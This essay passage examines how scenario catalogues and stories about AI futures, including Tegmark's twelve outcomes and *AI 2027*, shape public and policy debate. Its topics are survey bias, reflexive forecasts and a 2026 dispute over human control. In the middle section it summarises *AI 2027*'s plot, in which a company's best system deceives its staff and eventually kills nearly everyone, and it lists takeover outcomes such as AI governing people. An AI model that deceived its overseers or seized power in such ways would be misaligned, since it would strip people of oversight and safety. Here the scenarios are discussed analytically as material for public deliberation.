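Governments seldom use scenarios to test a particular policy. Volkery and Ribeiro (2009), in *Scenario Planning in Public Policy*, found that public bodies mostly use them earlier, to put an issue on the agenda and shape how people understand it. Parson and colleagues (2007), in *Global-Change Scenarios*, found that climate scenarios had mainly fed into further research and large scientific assessments, and that officials had rarely used one directly in a specific decision. If catalogues of AI endgames work similarly, they will affect what people argue about more than what governments do.

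### What a frame does

Framing means presenting a subject so that some of its features stand out, which affects how people, including experts, judge it. Sarma and colleagues discuss a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap may be justified, since employers could take a long time to adopt machines that already work. But wording also shifted the estimates for a single milestone by 10 to 15 years.

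A catalogue frames the future partly by fixing the options, because readers compare the listed futures with each other and seldom with unlisted ones. The names also affect how readers judge each future. Tegmark's "Enslaved god" is a superintelligence that people confine and use, and some readers who object to it may have accepted the same future under the name "Confined AI". The axes determine how the futures seem to differ. Globaia plots its futures by human control and wellbeing, so someone who cares most about whether AIs suffer cannot find that question on the graph.

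### Asking the public which future it wants

Tegmark presented his twelve scenarios to the public in a questionnaire, which he published in August 2017 on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation of which he was president. Respondents said when they thought AI would outperform people at all intellectual tasks and whether that would be good. Most of the other questions, such as who should control a superintelligence, also appear in Tegmark's book. Respondents also chose among the twelve scenarios.

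The institute displayed a running breakdown of the answers, at one stage from the first 14,866 people. They were not a random sample, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 0.8 percentage points, does not apply. The Future of Life Institute's *August 2017 Newsletter* (2017) invited subscribers to take part, and the institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) describes high engagement from "our readers". The report also says the survey "drew over 50,000 people", which may include visitors who never finished it.

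More volunteers would not have solved the problem. Suppose that 30% of the public wants superintelligence, and that these people are three times as likely as everyone else to take the survey. They will make up 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, of respondents, whether 1,000 people answer or a million. The institute also put the results on the same page as the invitation, so people could see earlier answers before giving their own.

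The way a long list divides up the possibilities can distort a vote as well as an estimate of probability. If 44% of respondents want a kindly AI to run the world but split equally between Benevolent dictator and Protector god, each option gets 22% and loses to the Egalitarian utopia with 30%. Merging the two options would put the kindly AI first, even though nobody had changed their mind.

The Future of Life Institute later used a better sample and asked about regulation instead. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a national survey of 2,000 American adults, three quarters of whom wanted strong regulation of AI development. They preferred oversight like that for medicines to self-regulation by the industry. This is much stronger evidence of what Americans think, but it measures how strictly they want the government to regulate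 companies, and people who agree on strict rules may still hope for opposite futures.

### How the twelve scenarios changed in retelling

Tegmark did not claim that his list was complete, but others soon treated it as complete. Foro CILAC, a science forum for Latin America and the Caribbean, told readers in *The 12 scenarios in which we could live* (2020) that "there are 12 possible scenarios" if AI surpasses human intelligence.

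By May 2026 the list had also been credited to a more prestigious source. In *MIT’s AI future scenarios range from ‘Star Trek’ utopia to human extinction* (2026), the American broadcaster Blaze Media wrote that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had "identified" the twelve outcomes. Tegmark is a professor there, but he chose the outcomes himself. Blaze Media's version still had twelve entries, though several were not Tegmark's. The table compares it with Conn's 2017 summary.

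| Scenario | Conn's summary, 2017 | Blaze Media's version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | A surveillance state run by people bans certain AI research | An AI creates an inescapable surveillance state |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people, who lament their fate | People live in protected comfort, as in a nature reserve |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions | Missing |
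| Descendants | AIs replace people, who see them as worthy heirs | Missing |
| Reversion | People return to a pre-technological life | Missing |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means before it builds superintelligence | Missing |
| Boredom | Not on the list | AI does everything so well that people lose their sense of purpose |
| Oops | Not on the list | People try to build an AI they can control, and fail |

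These changes are probably accidents of retelling, but together they alter the choice presented to readers. The 2026 version has no outcome in which people successfully confine a superintelligence or decide not to build one. Its only entry about people trying to control AI ends in failure. Someone who read only this version would not learn that a ban was once on the list, although the institute behind the original survey was by then campaigning for one.

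The programme's host, Pat Gray, called the first three scenarios "pretty decent options" and said of the surveillance state, "We're almost there now." He was comparing futures and deciding which he liked, as Tegmark had hoped readers would. He also used one scenario to describe the present, which a reader can do with any scenario that has a memorable name.

### *AI 2027* and its readers

*AI 2027* presents the future as a story instead of a list. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-writers in April 2025. In the story, an American company uses AI to automate its own research while China tries to catch up, and the company's staff then find signs that their best system is deceiving them. In one ending, the company presses on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and switches to systems it can understand better, and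 a small committee ends up directing a superintelligence.

The American vice-president, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read the story. When Douthat asked whether the United States might slow down, Vance worried that China would not, and that Americans could end up subject to Chinese AI. Characters in the story race for much the same reason. The scenario gave the two men a shared question, but it did not persuade Vance to accept a slowdown, which leads to the story's better ending. His remark doesn't show that the story changed any policy.

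Researchers also took the scenario seriously. Sarma and colleagues cite it in their RAND report and thank Kokotajlo for his feedback. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, who defends a rival view of AI as "normal technology", so the scenario did not displace other accounts in that report.

Critics objected mainly to the evidence behind the dates. Ali Farhadi, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to rest on scientific evidence. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a blogger known as titotal, made a more technical objection. Some of the project's calculations assumed that the length of task AI can complete would double at an ever faster rate. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The curve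 reaches infinity on that date however weak AI is at the start, so the date depends on the assumed acceleration and hardly at all on what AI can do today. This is a good reason to distrust the calculation, but it doesn't show that the dates are far wrong, and AI has advanced quickly since.

The title of AI 2027 also shapes the debate. Kokotajlo's own median estimate for AGI had moved to 2028 by the time the story appeared, but people remember the year in the title. If 2027 passes without the events the story describes, many will conclude that the whole account was mistaken, including the parts that do not depend on the date.

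The two endings focus attention on the choice between racing and slowing down. Somebody builds superintelligence in both, so readers who want nobody to build it have no ending to support, and neither do readers who object to rule by a small committee. Kokotajlo and his co-writers tried to limit this effect by saying that the story was not a recommendation and offering prizes for alternative scenarios, but imagining a third ending still takes more work than choosing between two that are already written.

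### Accounts that change the future they describe

An account of the future can change that future because people act on it, an effect called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues explain that optimistic forecasts of AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed up progress, while pessimistic forecasts may discourage investment or make people complacent.

Their main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry began to base its plans on it, and companies tried to keep pace because they expected their rivals to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". This helped because suppliers and chipmakers could plan around the same dates. Shared expectations about AI might likewise help governments and researchers prepare safety measures in time. But forecasters and AI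 companies belong to the same social circles, so they may also share mistakes, and a mistaken forecast could lead everyone to adopt the same bad plan.

A warning can have the opposite effect and prevent what it describes. Suppose that the chance of an AI disaster is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by half a point. If *f* is the published forecast, the chance becomes

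*p* = 30% − 0.5*f*

Publishing a forecast of 30% lowers the chance to 15%, so the forecast becomes wrong once people believe it. Only a forecast of 20% stays true after publication, since 30% − 0.5 × 20% = 20%. A forecaster who wanted to prevent the disaster would be tempted to publish a higher number.

*AI 2027* might frighten officials into inspecting AI companies, or it might convince them that a rival is about to win and that they must hurry. Readers won't be able to tell from the outcome alone which effect it had. If no disaster follows, admirers can credit the warning and critics can call it a false alarm. Deciding who is right would require evidence that particular people acted differently because they had read the story.

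### A service to the public or a hold over it

One argument for using catalogues to frame public debate is that people cannot choose a future they have never pictured. Without a catalogue, they would probably rely on a worse frame. Foro CILAC introduces Tegmark's scenarios by noting that superintelligent machines in films always plan to dominate the world. A reader who has only that picture in mind gains a great deal from seeing eleven others.

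Stories also let people without technical training join the discussion. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 studies that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Researchers had used the scenarios to anticipate threats, find out what people need, and help marginalised groups imagine technologies of their own.

The same review quotes the opposing view from Selin, who studies how people construct futures. Selin wrote in 2006 that scenarios are "always selective and political", even when their writers try to be objective. Someone has to choose which worlds to describe, and that choice favours some people's concerns over others'.

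Public attention then narrows the selection further, usually towards the extremes. The Future of Life Institute's work in 2017 gives a rough comparison. Its survey on twelve possible futures drew about 50,000 people, while *Slaughterbots*, its seven-minute film about a single future in which cheap drones kill people on a large scale, received about 60 million views. A film is easier to share than a questionnaire, and one person can account for several views, but a difference of more than a thousandfold suggests that extreme scenarios spread more widely. The film openly argued for a ban, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell presented it at a United Nations event.

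News coverage is similarly selective. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines about a survey of 2,778 AI researchers all repeated one result, a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey's median dates of 2047 and 2116 would have been at least as useful to someone choosing a career.

Vivid scenarios can mislead specialists as well, as happened in climate science. Researchers designed the RCP8.5 pathway to explore very high greenhouse gas emissions. Many later writers used the same numbers but called the pathway "business as usual", as if it described what would happen without new policies. Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* that this label presented an increasingly unlikely worst case as the expected one.

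Whoever writes the list also gains some power over the result. Suppose that the public divides into three equal groups with the following preferences.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious people | Nobody builds superintelligence | People direct it | It governs people |
| Technology enthusiasts | People direct it | It governs people | Nobody builds it |
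| People who distrust all rulers | It governs people | Nobody builds it | People direct it |

If the list contains only a ban and human direction, the ban wins by two to one, because those who distrust rulers prefer it. Human direction beats AI government by the same margin, and so does AI government against a ban. An author who offers the public only two of these futures has therefore chosen the winner, even if everyone votes honestly and both descriptions are fair.

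Many of the people who write lists want a particular result. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announced the Future of Life Institute's campaign against superintelligence. Miotti, who co-wrote the paper that sorts experts into three doctrines, works for ControlAI, which campaigns for the same cause. These commitments give readers a reason to check for omissions, though they don't make either list wrong. The institute's campaign also shows the political value of offering one simple choice. Its supporters range from Steve Bannon, a prominent voice on the American right, to Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. They would probably disagree about which of Tegmark's twelve worlds to build, but they could agree to oppose building superintelligence.

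A catalogue widens the choice for someone whose only picture of the future with AI comes from a film, but narrows it for a legislature that treats the entries as its full set of options. The best way to keep the benefit is to let the public help write the entries. Barnett and colleagues describe four levels of participation: a project can consult people, include them, collaborate with them or give them ownership. Tegmark's questionnaire stayed at the lowest level, since respondents could pick a future but not add one. *60+ Possible Futures* went further by accepting readers' suggestions.

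People may well raise different subjects when nobody gives them a list. In *Particip-AI* (2024), 295 members of the public thought up uses for AI. When they named the tasks that AI would change most, medicine came up in 13.9% of cases, and education and research in 10.5% each. Uses that affect society as a whole rose from 0.3% of their ideas for present AI to 8.7% for future AI. The study suggests that many people would begin with medicine and education, which hardly appear in the catalogues. But the participants were suggesting uses rather than endgames, so the study doesn't show what people would put in place of Tegmark's scenarios.

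### The dispute over human control

In November 2026, the dispute over handover made human control the main point of disagreement in the public debate about where AI should lead. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported the views of some Anthropic employees and earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

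Part of the dispute was about framing. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. A passenger's life depends on the car's decisions, but the passenger still chooses where to go, and voters still decide whether such cars may use the roads. Axios stood by its report. "Free will", "control" and "decision-making" are different, and someone could give up a little decision-making without giving up free will or control.

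Within days the axis had reached international politics. In a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact".

The catalogues had used this axis for years, but there is no evidence that they caused the dispute. People feared rule by machines long before Tegmark wrote, and AI's growing abilities are reason enough to argue about control now. The catalogues are useful for showing what the argument leaves out. Tegmark's 1984 scenario would satisfy a rule that humans must stay in control, because people run its surveillance state. So would Enslaved god, even if the people who control the superintelligence are tyrants. Such a rule also doesn't cover how well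 people live, or whether they keep any real influence once AI does most of the work.

Burnham's proposed compact is broader than the slogan. Besides human oversight, it would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could address which humans are in control, provided the inspectors do not answer to the people they inspect.
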